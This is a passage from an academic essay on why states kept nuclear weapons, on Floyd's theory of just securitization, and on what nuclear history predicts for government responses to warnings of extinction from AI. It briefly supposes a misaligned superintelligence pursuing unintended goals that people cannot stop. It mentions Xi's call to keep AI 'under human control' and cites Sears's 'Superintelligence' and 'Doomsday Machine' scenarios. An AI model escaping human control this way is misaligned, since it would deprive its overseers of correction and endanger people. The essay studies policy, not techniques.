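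Part of the explanation is that people express fear when a question mentions nuclear war but rarely bring it up when asked to name the country's most important problem. In *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) found two main reasons for this gap. Respondents saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were problems "here and now". They also thought they could do nothing about nuclear war.

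Only the first reason fits the tragedy of the uncommons. The second is a feeling of powerlessness, which should weaken when someone offers a remedy that looks achievable. In the early 1980s 77 per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, and in June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. The freeze proposal made a difference, but most of its supporters still took no part in the campaign.

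Later polls follow a similar pattern. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns. In a late 2025 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans thought their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 65 per cent were worried. Issues & Insights (2026) found in February that 62 per cent were concerned about nuclear conflict with Russia or China, though only 27 per cent were "very concerned". Distance in time cannot explain inaction among people who expect a war within a decade. Powerlessness, or the habit of giving pollsters alarming answers without much thought, explains the recent figures better.

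Politicians can therefore ignore public opinion with little political risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91 per cent of registered voters in a January 2026 poll wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits on nuclear weapons. The Initiative campaigns for such agreements and helped commission the poll. In a Verasight poll in March, 39 per cent of Americans opposed expanding the arsenal, 28 per cent favoured it and a quarter were neutral.

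The public pays little attention to nuclear weapons and may also be less cautious about them than officials. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran the same kind of survey experiment on members of the public and on American officers and strategists, and found the public considerably more willing to support using nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the weapons gave answers closer to the experts'. Academic interest has also been limited. Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles on people's responses to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, many of them isolated studies.

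### Identity

The explanations so far assume that governments weigh advantages and disadvantages, even if they do so badly. Lewis-Jones doubts this, arguing that because deterrence puts a state's survival at risk, the motive must be ontological security, a stable sense of self. Lewis-Jones takes from the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen the idea that even dangerous routines can provide it. A country in a long confrontation knows who it is and who its enemies are. NATO, for example, has made nuclear weapons part of its definition of itself by declaring that it will remain a nuclear alliance "as long as nuclear weapons exist".

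Lewis-Jones also thinks identity could help end reliance on nuclear weapons. A liberal democracy that threatens to kill millions of civilians contradicts its own commitment to human rights and law, so disarmament could bring its conduct closer to its self-image.

The first step in this argument is weak. A leader may know that deterrence could fail and still believe that disarming first would be more dangerous. Keeping the weapons would then be an attempt to survive, even if a mistaken one. The identity explanation works better where the military need is less obvious. In his 2010 memoir, Tony Blair accepted that Britain's nuclear submarines had less use as a deterrent after the Cold War. He kept them because giving them up would have been too great a loss of national status and, in an uncertain world, too great a risk. He may not have known which reason mattered more.

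### Ideology

*The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland 2021) examines the ideas that make the present nuclear arrangements seem sensible. "Nuclear order" usually means the mixture of deterrence, arms control and limits on proliferation that took shape in the 1960s. Its supporters describe it as a practical compromise between uncontrolled spread and abolition. Egeland calls it an ideology, meaning the "imaginary maps" that people use to understand the world and act in it.

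Egeland's main evidence is the series of articles that Kissinger and three other retired American statesmen published in *The Wall Street Journal* between 2007 and 2013. The four compared a world without nuclear weapons to a mountaintop that nobody can yet see, and called for a more stable form of deterrence and a modernized weapons infrastructure. Egeland thinks the articles restated established policy, though many readers took them as a challenge to it. A shared goal with no target date makes the present inequality between states look temporary. The disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar function. The superpowers included it reluctantly, because other states refused to accept permanent second-class status.

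Egeland identifies two assumptions that keep nuclear disarmament out of reach. The first is that states naturally want nuclear weapons, so "responsible" powers must keep theirs in case a dangerous government gets them. In fact, only a minority of states have ever tried to build them. The second is that nuclear weapons automatically give their owners power over others, although Israel's did not prevent the 1973 war and Britain's did not prevent Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982.

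Many diplomats do not believe that the nuclear powers intend to disarm. Egeland uses the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea of "cynical reason" to explain how the ideology survives their disbelief: people see through an official story but go along with it because they expect someone else to block any change. McNamara, for instance, asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he believed he would lose credibility by asking for fewer. Egeland also describes how Germany pledged in 2009 to seek the removal of American nuclear weapons from its soil, then backed down after former officials and research institutes in other NATO countries sharply criticized the pledge.

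This explanation is the hardest to disprove, because Egeland can count both opposition to disarmament and support for gradual disarmament as signs of the ideology. It also has to explain why the number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths if the goal of disarmament serves mainly to justify the status quo. Egeland replies that enough weapons remain to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter and that all nine nuclear-armed states are renewing their forces.

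### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict that governments will keep their nuclear weapons, so the fact that governments have done so does not help to choose among them. The explanations differ in their predictions about particular cases.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Arsenals shrink and grow with fear of other powers | Britain and France kept theirs through the 1990s |
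| Entrenchment | Small, young programmes are easier to give up | The United States destroyed a large chemical arsenal |
| Neglect of rare disasters | Support for restraint rises after a vivid scare and then fades | Many Americans expect a nuclear war soon but do nothing |
| Identity | States keep the weapons even where the military case is weak | Israel does not publicly acknowledge the weapons it keeps |
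| Ideology | Officials hold back proposals that they privately favour | Reagan and Gorbachev openly discussed abolition at Reykjavik |

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, dismantling six bombs around 1990. Its disarmament is consistent with several explanations, so this case alone cannot show which is right. The programme was small and secret, which fits the entrenchment explanation. But rivalry was also easing as the war on South Africa's borders ended, and a secret bomb could hardly have become part of a public identity.

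Private records are more promising. A minister who writes in a diary that the weapons are useless but the allies would never allow a change shows cynical reason. One who calculates that war is unlikely before the next election is closer to the tragedy of the uncommons. A researcher could also compare what officials said in office with what they said after retirement. The four American statesmen called for abolition only after leaving power, which fits the ideology explanation but also the simpler one that retired officials no longer have to answer for the consequences.

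Rivalry best explains changes in the size of arsenals, but the other explanations are more useful for explaining why reductions stopped so far short of zero.

### The nuclear situation in 2025 and 2026

Recent events support this division. As relations between the great powers worsened, the reductions slowed and the agreements behind them collapsed. Kause and colleagues trace the decline to the United States' decision in 2001 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Russia responded by withdrawing from a second strategic arms treaty and developing weapons to get past the defences. By 2020 the United States had also left the 1987 missile treaty and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Evidence of a Chinese build-up emerged in 2021, and in 2022 Russia made nuclear threats during its war on Ukraine.

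New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie* notes that the two arsenals were then without limits for the first time in fifty years. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for at least another year, and 85 per cent of Trump voters in a poll for the Initiative favoured accepting. The five recognized nuclear powers own all but about 500 of the world's warheads. Ninety-five countries have signed the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and 74 are full parties.

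European governments that fear Russia and doubt American protection have been looking for a replacement. In a report launched around the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, the European Nuclear Study Group considered stronger French and British forces, a common European deterrent, new national arsenals and a purely conventional defence. The group warned that conventional defence alone was unlikely to provide a credible independent deterrent. On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron announced a strategy of "forward deterrence". France will enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades and cooperate more closely on nuclear matters with Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden.

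Rivalry explains the timing, since the change followed Russia's invasion and doubts about Washington. It also quickly overcame national identities of another kind, as in Sweden, which had given up its own bomb project in the 1960s and had long campaigned for disarmament. Egeland's theory fits the range of options better, because three of the four relied on nuclear weapons and the study group doubted the fourth.

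Davis and Erästö doubt the premise of the debate because they see little evidence that Russia intends to attack NATO territory. They think its nuclear threats reflect weakness in a war against an opponent with stronger backers. The threats may have kept NATO out of the fighting, but they did not stop Western governments from sending tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles. Governments of countries closer to Russia would answer that they cannot base their plans on its present intentions, which may change faster than they can strengthen their defences.

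Their stronger criticism concerns the allies' role. A joint French-German statement gives Germany a part in managing escalation below the nuclear level, including with long-range conventional missiles. A French research institute had suggested in October 2025 that European forces could learn from Ukraine's strikes on Russian early-warning radars and bomber bases, which did not provoke a nuclear response. Davis and Erästö warn that Russia might react very differently if a nuclear-armed alliance did the same, because it could mistake the strikes for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces and use them first. It is unclear whether the French plan includes such targets. If it does, Europe would be trying to deter a limited war with preparations that could make such a war more likely to turn nuclear.

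## Would a humanity-centred framing have been safer?

In his dissertation abstract, reprinted on *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears describes the "recurrent failure" of states to take extraordinary action for humankind's survival. The governments with nuclear weapons refused the joint restraint that scientists and campaigners asked of them. But calling this a failure also implies that people would have been safer if those governments had agreed, and a defender of deterrence can admit the refusal and still call it wise. Considine borrows a distinction from the nuclear scholars Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland that fits this dispute, between security "thanks to" nuclear weapons and security "from" them.

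### The long peace

The two world wars killed more than 70 million people within thirty-one years. Since 1945 the great powers have fought no war close to that scale. Chinese and American troops fought in Korea, and Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, but neither conflict became a general war. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this record "the long peace". He attributed it partly to a simple balance between two powers, satellites that let each side count the other's missiles, and unwritten rules against fighting each other directly. He also thought nuclear weapons had made leaders much more cautious than their predecessors.

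The realist Kenneth Waltz argued that fear of nuclear retaliation should restrain even poor or reckless decision-makers. Before a conventional war, a government can misjudge the two armies and attack because it expects to win. Nuclear weapons leave less room for such mistakes, since a few warheads that survived the attack could destroy the attacker's main cities. In 1981, Waltz argued that a slow spread of the weapons to more countries might make war rarer still.

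The British scholar William Walker makes a more guarded case, which *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony* (Vaughan, 2024) summarizes and then rejects. Walker describes a "global nuclear order" in which a few states deter one another and the rest abstain from nuclear weapons, partly because of treaty promises and allied protection. He admits that this order is unequal and that powerful states may break its rules, but considers it humankind's best hope of avoiding extinction in a nuclear war. He therefore defends national deterrence for humanity's sake. He also wants to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which Waltz was willing to accept, so the defenders of deterrence disagree about what keeps the peace.

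They also argue that abolition would reward cheating. Ten hidden warheads add little to a country's power when its rival has thousands, but in a disarmed world they would give their owner a monopoly until another country rebuilt. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that disarmed powers would therefore keep plans to rearm quickly, and that any crisis could start a race to do so first. Lewis-Jones, who wants far-reaching disarmament, accepts Charles Glaser's warning that a failed attempt could be highly destabilizing. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a nuclear ban would remove that safeguard.

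### Luck

Pelopidas replies that the world has survived partly by luck, and that scholars and officials overestimate how well leaders can manage a nuclear crisis. In a passage that Lewis-Jones quotes, Pelopidas calls it a "technological utopia" to bet on another seventy years without an unintended nuclear explosion. People often make the same criticism of abolition, dismissing it as utopian.

The Cuban missile crisis illustrates his point. Some of Kennedy's advisers pressed for an invasion of Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the submarine's captain ordered the torpedo made ready and other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him, though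 historians dispute the details. Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war and were trying to avoid it, but neither could control a submarine that had lost touch with Moscow.

Defenders of deterrence can answer that Arkhipov was probably afraid of nuclear war too, so the same near miss can support either side. They can also argue that a long series of accidents without an explosion suggests that the safeguards work. Campbell Craig, a historian of realist thought, credits "nuclear fear" with keeping the superpowers from war, but still concludes that only a world state can make people safe.

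The absence of a great war since 1945 does not show whether a humanity-centred framing would have been safer, because nuclear weapons may not be what prevented one. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had gained from it, would have prevented a third world war anyway. The peace may also be only a long lull in the older pattern of war. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from such a lull.

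Even if the bomb has made great wars rarer, it has also made them potentially far deadlier, so its effect on safety depends on numbers nobody has. If the great powers would otherwise fight a war every fifty years that killed 60 million people, the average toll would be 1.2 million deaths a year. Lili Xia and colleagues, whose work Lewis-Jones cites, estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine. On these figures, deterrence would save lives on average only if the yearly chance of such a war were below about one in 4,200. If a nuclear war killed 500 million people instead, the threshold would be about one in 420.

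Eighty-one years without a nuclear war do not show which side of the threshold the world is on, because a yearly risk several times as high as one in 4,200 would probably have left the same record. Lewis-Jones would set a stricter threshold because civilization might never recover from a nuclear war, which would also harm all later generations. But a disarmed world would also have a nuclear risk, since countries could rearm in a crisis, and nobody can estimate that risk either. Vaughan complains that scholars have written many plans for dismantling and verifying warheads but have hardly asked what a world without them would be like.

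### Who would speak for humanity?

Sears's framework of existential security could also do harm unrelated to the risk of war. Hobson and Corry doubt that "security" can be carried over from the state to the species, and they ask whom the framework would serve.

Hobson and Corry start with the word "humanity". Colonial powers excluded some peoples from it as "savages", and even an inclusive use can hide how unequally people cause and suffer extreme risks. Drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, they argue that power would go to whoever decides what humanity is and how to protect it. They fear that this would be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. According to a summary from the British International Studies Association, Considine makes the related point that somebody would first have to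 create the political community such an elite could speak for.

Nuclear diplomacy gives some support to this fear, since Baruch appealed to the peoples of the world on behalf of a plan that let only his own country, the United States, keep bombs during the transition.

Sears provides part of an answer, because mutual restraint among states does not need a single authority with power over everyone. If restraint bound the strongest states first, it would also be hard to describe as their domination of others. But this answer depends on those states going first. Neither superpower's formal proposal in 1946 met that condition, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no date for disarmament.

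Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is close and has an identifiable cause, while a risk concerns conditions that might allow harm later. Emergency measures against everything that might go wrong would have no obvious limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance and preventive policing of the whole planet. This objection is weaker for nuclear weapons than for most other dangers. Missiles on alert have known owners and fairly well-known effects, and inspectors would need to watch mines, factories and military bases rather than whole populations.

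A world state is a more troubling prospect, because some people who share Sears's aims want one. Lewis-Jones describes Craig's proposal that the great powers compromise to create an authority with a monopoly on the weapons of war. Craig thinks they must do this before a nuclear war because they could not do it afterwards. But no outside power could resist such a state if it became a tyranny, and a civil war inside it could still be nuclear.

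Daniel Deudney offers the best reply. He shares Craig's view of the danger but not his remedy. He thinks that deep and verified arms control could end the danger without a central government, and that states are far more likely to agree to mutual reductions than to give a world body decisive military power. Lewis-Jones accepts that such arms control could be enough if it removed the danger that a severe nuclear winter poses to civilization. Fears about emergency powers also apply to those that deterrence already requires, such as an American president's authority to launch nuclear weapons without asking Congress.

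### Devaluing the weapons or controlling them

Wæver's preference for desecuritization suggests a less risky course than either an arms race or a world emergency. The end of the Cold War is the best evidence for it. Gorbachev did appeal to human survival, but the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals came after the two sides had stopped treating each other as mortal enemies, and no world authority supervised them.

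Lewis-Jones argues that the enmity faded while the weapons stayed legitimate and ready for use. When NATO and Russia came to see each other as threats again, after 2014 and especially after 2022, they could still rely on deterrence. Desecuritization also requires that an enemy no longer seem like one, and governments cannot easily bring that about during a war in Europe.

Lewis-Jones therefore separates two ways of opposing nuclear weapons that people often treat as the same. Campaigners who *desecuritize deterrence* try to make the weapons less legitimate and less valuable. The British scholar Nick Ritchie describes the goal as lowering their value until a country no longer thinks them worth keeping. This happens slowly, through ordinary politics, with no deadline. To *securitize humanity* is to declare that nuclear weapons have put the species in an emergency and to demand exceptional measures.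 Lewis-Jones thinks these would probably include a supranational body taking control of the weapons, and he suggests the UN Security Council.

Lewis-Jones thinks devaluation is too slow and too easy to reverse. Ritchie concedes that nuclear weapons could lose much of their value while people still accepted their use in an extreme case. Lewis-Jones adds that campaigners who pursue only devaluation may do harm by prolonging the failure to treat the danger as an emergency.

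The distinction is useful, but campaigns sometimes use the language of one approach to advance the other. Considine notes that the Humanitarian Pledge, which came out of a 2014 conference in Vienna, warned that nuclear explosions could threaten "the survival of humanity". Supporters of the pledge went on to negotiate the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which works mainly by making them illegitimate.

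Global control also has serious problems, most of which Lewis-Jones admits. He expects world government to be deeply unpopular and says some of its risks may be unknowable. The Security Council's permanent members already include all the nuclear-armed great powers, so he accepts that the new authority would look like a hegemon at first. This concedes a good deal to Hobson and Corry. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no permanent seat, and each would have to hand over its bombs to a body that includes an adversary or an adversary's ally. Lewis-Jones calls the prospects of success "marginal" while the great powers are rivals. In a later article for The Loop, he asks for renewed arms control talks with Russia and China and suggests eliminating short-range nuclear weapons, which ordinary diplomacy could achieve.

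### Floyd's conditions for a just securitization

Lewis-Jones argues that humanity's claim should come first, relying on Rita Floyd's theory, which adapts the just war tradition's moral limits on war to emergency measures in general. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd lists five conditions for starting a securitization. The table applies each one to the bomb.

| Condition | Requirement | Nuclear deterrence | Global control for humanity's sake |
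|---|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to survival or essential character | Met if attack or conquest was likely enough | Met if a civilization-ending war is likely enough |
| Just referent | Something morally worth defending | Doubtful for Stalin's Soviet Union, stronger for democracies | Met, since human beings matter for their own sake |
| Right intention | A sincere aim to protect it | Mixed with concern for status and budgets | Stronger for the scientists of 1945 than for the diplomats of mid-1946 |
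| Proportionality | More expected good than harm | Depends on the unknown risk of war | Depends on the unknown dangers of enforcement |
| Chance of success | Reasonable, and better than that of less harmful options | No nuclear war so far, for whatever reason | Very poor in 1946 |

Lewis-Jones puts most weight on the just reason, because he contrasts symbolic threats to the state with physical annihilation. Floyd's definition does not support so sharp a contrast, because it also includes dangers to the "essential character" of a political order. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence to the Soviet Union in 1940, so a neighbour's fear of conquest was not merely symbolic. Both framings can therefore rest on a real threat, and the choice between them depends more on proportionality and the chance of success.

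Floyd also sets conditions on how governments may act once a securitization has begun. The measures must suit the threat and cause as little harm as possible, and officials must respect certain human rights. McNamara's "assured destruction" could hardly have met these conditions if anyone had carried it out. Preparing the threat caused harm even though nobody carried it out. Considine counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. The American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958 alone had a combined force equal to about 1.6 Hiroshima bombs a day over that period.

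A just securitization must also end once the threat that justified it is gone. After 1991 this requirement gave governments a moral reason to stop relying on nuclear weapons, or at least to justify the policy again. They could reply that Russia still had its missiles, and Floyd allows a securitization to continue against related new threats.

Meeting the five conditions makes a securitization permissible but not obligatory. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her 2024 book, Floyd argues that a duty to securitize arises only when people have tried less harmful measures at least once and these have clearly failed. This requirement of last resort replaces the chance-of-success condition. She makes an exception when there is already enough evidence that the alternatives would not work, as when a government must respond to missiles in flight.

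The replacement helps Lewis-Jones, since global control no longer has to be likely to succeed if everything milder has failed. But it is hard to say that everything milder has failed. Arms control and better relations removed most of the world's warheads, though many of the agreements have since collapsed. Proportionality still applies, so the harm from a failed attempt would count against global control.

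Floyd's theory also assigns duties mainly to states. *States and the Obligation to Securitize* (Floyd 2024) argues that, under the right conditions, a state has an overriding duty to protect people living in its own territory. This seems to support the national framing, but for nuclear war that duty may coincide with a duty to humanity, because a state cannot protect its own people from famine after a nuclear winter without also sparing everyone else.

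The criminologist Ian Loader, commenting in the same symposium, doubts that such conditions would guide officials in practice. He argues that officials often deny they are securitizing anything and make these decisions in moments of excitement and anxiety. This is less of a problem for nuclear weapons than for a sudden crisis, because governments have had eighty years to examine nuclear policy in calmer times.

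Any of those governments could have considered a smaller change than abolition. Waltz thought a modest force was enough to deter an attack if it could survive a first strike, so his argument for the long peace does not require arsenals as large as those the superpowers built. If each side had kept a few hundred such warheads, their leaders would still have had good reason to be afraid, and a failure of deterrence would probably have killed far fewer people. A rival might hope to destroy a small force in a surprise attack, and allies might doubt its protection. But reductions to that level need no world government, and cheating would bring less advantage than under abolition because the other side could still retaliate. The charge of failure is therefore much stronger against the size and readiness of the arsenals than against the refusal to abolish them in 1946.

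## What does the nuclear case predict for warnings of extinction by AI?

Sears (2019) expected governments to repeat much of the history of nuclear weapons with artificial intelligence. In *Scientific Progress vs. Power Politics*, he wrote that "Power politics will intervene in humanity's technological futures", as it had in nuclear physics. He asked whether AI research would turn into an arms race, and whether governments that worried about falling behind would make a misaligned "superintelligence" more likely. Such an AI would be far better than people at almost every kind of thinking and would pursue goals its makers did not intend, and people might be unable to stop it.

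### Sears's own AI case

Sears's third case study starts in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the dangers of superintelligence and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Belfield reports in *Nathan Sears* that Sears counted the case as a failure. Gideon Futerman, a researcher who later applied Sears's dissertation to newer events, concludes from it that governments had come to treat AI as a means to national supremacy.

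Sears's verdict implies that the distribution of power, domestic actors and leaders' beliefs all favoured the national framing of AI. The distribution of power fits this well up to October 2022, when Lecavalier and Stiles say he defended the dissertation. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips in the month of his defence. The domestic actors fit too. In 2021 a national security commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI. The scientists who feared superintelligence had no comparable official platform.

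Leaders' beliefs are harder to assess. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but few heads of government had said anything about superintelligence. In 1945 Truman had publicly accepted that there was no defence against the bomb, so his growing fear of the Soviet Union competed with a danger he acknowledged. Leaders in 2022 may not have believed the warning about AI, in which case fear of a rival outweighed fear of extinction only because they barely feared extinction.

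It is also doubtful that anyone had yet tried to securitize AI on humanity's behalf. Sears counts a case as a failure only if someone proposed extraordinary action. The best-known early appeal was a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. More than 11,000 people signed the letter, which asked for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". This was a request for research funding and attention, well within ordinary politics.

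Later events test Sears's theory better, because he could not have fitted it to them. He was planning a paper on AI and great power politics, with a "Superintelligence" scenario and a "Doomsday Machine" scenario, when he died in March 2023. Two months later, the heads of the leading AI companies warned publicly of human extinction from AI.

### Predictions that could turn out to be wrong

The nuclear history suggests four predictions about AI. Sears did not state them in this form, and only the prediction about rivals follows directly from his theory. The others generalize from the scientists' campaign of 1945, the treaties the great powers accepted, and strategists' use of the fear of annihilation to argue for deterrence.

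| If | then | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| experts believe that a technology could destroy humankind, | scientists and developers raise the alarm before governments do. | Governments raise it while the people building the technology deny the danger. |
| the warning reaches great powers while power is shifting between them, | officials present the main danger as a rival getting the technology first. | Both rivals treat the technology itself as the main danger and limit their own work on it. |
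| officials and strategists come to believe the warning, | they use it as a reason to stay ahead. | Governments that accept the danger slow their own work. |
| the great powers agree on restraint, | the agreement takes little from them that they value. | A leading power gives up something it wanted, for humanity's sake. |

The theory allows that warnings can succeed, so each prediction must be conditional. Sears would expect the humanity framing to do better if power were stable and the leading governments trusted each other. Evidence from a period when the United States and China were on bad terms can therefore confirm only part of his argument.

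### Scientists and developers raise the alarm

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by the head of a Geneva security institute, calls it a "stark warning". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no government had said anything as strong.

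The prediction held, but it was easy to get right. People who build a technology usually understand it before officials do, so a theory of bureaucratic ignorance would also predict that they warn first. The order does show that, as in 1945, the warning began with people who had no authority to carry out a remedy.

The statement also lacked part of the usual plot of a securitizing speech. It named an existential threat to humankind but proposed no measure and identified no point beyond which delay would be fatal. This probably helped it attract signatures, since a company head could sign without promising to stop anything. An earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, in March 2023, had asked for a pause in developing the most powerful models, and CyberScoop notes that the leading companies did not heed it.

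In October 2025 the institute circulated a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which contained the complete securitization plot. Its supporters argued that competition between companies could push development past a point of no return, and offered prohibition as the way out. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories included Steve Bannon, the strategist and ally of Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. Mullen had already left office when he signed, like the four statesmen who called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2007.

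A poll published with the call found that 64 per cent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the existing, largely unregulated development. The institute had an interest in the result, and respondents gave nothing up by agreeing with a cautious statement. Similarly, in 1945 most Americans favoured an agreement on the bomb, but few accepted the international control it would have required.

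### The danger becomes a rival

The Bletchley Declaration is the best early evidence against the prediction that governments will turn a common danger into a dispute with a rival. At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They added, in a passage that GCSP quotes, that many of the risks "are inherently international in nature". Although relations between Washington and Beijing were poor, both governments signed a text that presented the technology as the danger.

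Extinction was also a serious concern in the American debate at the time. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements from policymakers and experts in both countries. One American speaker mentioned Hinton's fear of "the end of humanity" and concluded, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". But two weeks before the Bletchley meeting, the Biden administration had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The administration was describing AI as a threat both to humanity and to national security, as American officials had described nuclear weapons in 1946, and it based its binding rules on national security.

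Later summits moved away from the subject. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety promises. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain declined. The 2026 summit in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but GCSP describes the international efforts so far as mostly disjointed and reactive.

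American policy turned explicitly to rivalry over the same period. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people in every mental task. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes both documents as signs that influential people now expect such a race and want their country to win it. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that "America's goal must be to dominate the future".

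The prediction holds for the United States from 2025, but Sears's first variable, the balance of power, does not easily explain the timing. The balance between the United States and China was already shifting in 2023, when the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration. The change of president explains the difference more directly, which would make leaders' beliefs the important variable. One could reply that the American lead looked smaller after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025. Sears's theory is compatible with both explanations, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

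Trump's language also fits the prediction imperfectly. Nitze and his colleagues had described the Soviet Union as a threat to civilization, whereas "dominate the future" describes a prize. A government can race for a prize without persuading anyone that the country's survival is at stake. The commission's proposal uses the national framing in full, but much of the administration's policy looks more like ordinary economic ambition that leaves out the extinction warning rather than redirecting it at China.

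Two academic studies suggest that sorting policies into a national framing or a humanity framing misses much of how people discuss and govern AI's dangers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements by government agencies, scientific and technical organizations and the media. It finds the tension that Sears described between national securitization and claims on behalf of humanity, but it also finds a "risk-based" framing, which supports prevention through ordinary regulation and names no enemy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and concludes that they talk about AI's dangers in similar terms but govern them very differently. China, for example, treats these dangers as challenges to social stability and national development.

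### What does Beijing mean by control?

Chinese leaders have used the language of common danger more consistently than American ones. In July 2025, days after Trump presented his plan, Premier Li Qiang said the world urgently needed a consensus on balancing AI development against its security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). President Xi Jinping went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

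Taken literally, that sentence rejects national securitization. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, gives reasons to be cautious about that reading. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found in the Chinese text Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" over AI in particular, a phrase missing from the official English version. But Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant the loss of control that Western researchers fear from superintelligence. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal had just used it to include preserving human judgment.

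A realist would compare Xi with Gromyko, who asked in 1946 for an immediate ban on a weapon that only the United States had. The country that is behind gains most from restraint, so its appeal to humankind may be a tactic. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gives some evidence against this reading. In Lu's account, Chinese officials considered the safety of the most general models a distant concern while China's own models lagged, and paid more attention to it as those models approached the American level. If the appeal were purely tactical, China should have pressed it hardest when it was furthest behind. Lu also offers a less flattering explanation, that a government seeking world leadership has to show that it shares other countries' concerns.

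Xi's concrete promises were about spreading AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and said China would give thirty countries access to an AI weather-warning system. He also welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement was signed in Shanghai that week. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the organization as an answer to the needs of the Global South. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over who writes the rules. But she also expects stricter testing of Chinese models before release, which would limit Chinese companies.

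China's draft export controls of October 2026 are easier to interpret. AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that China had proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

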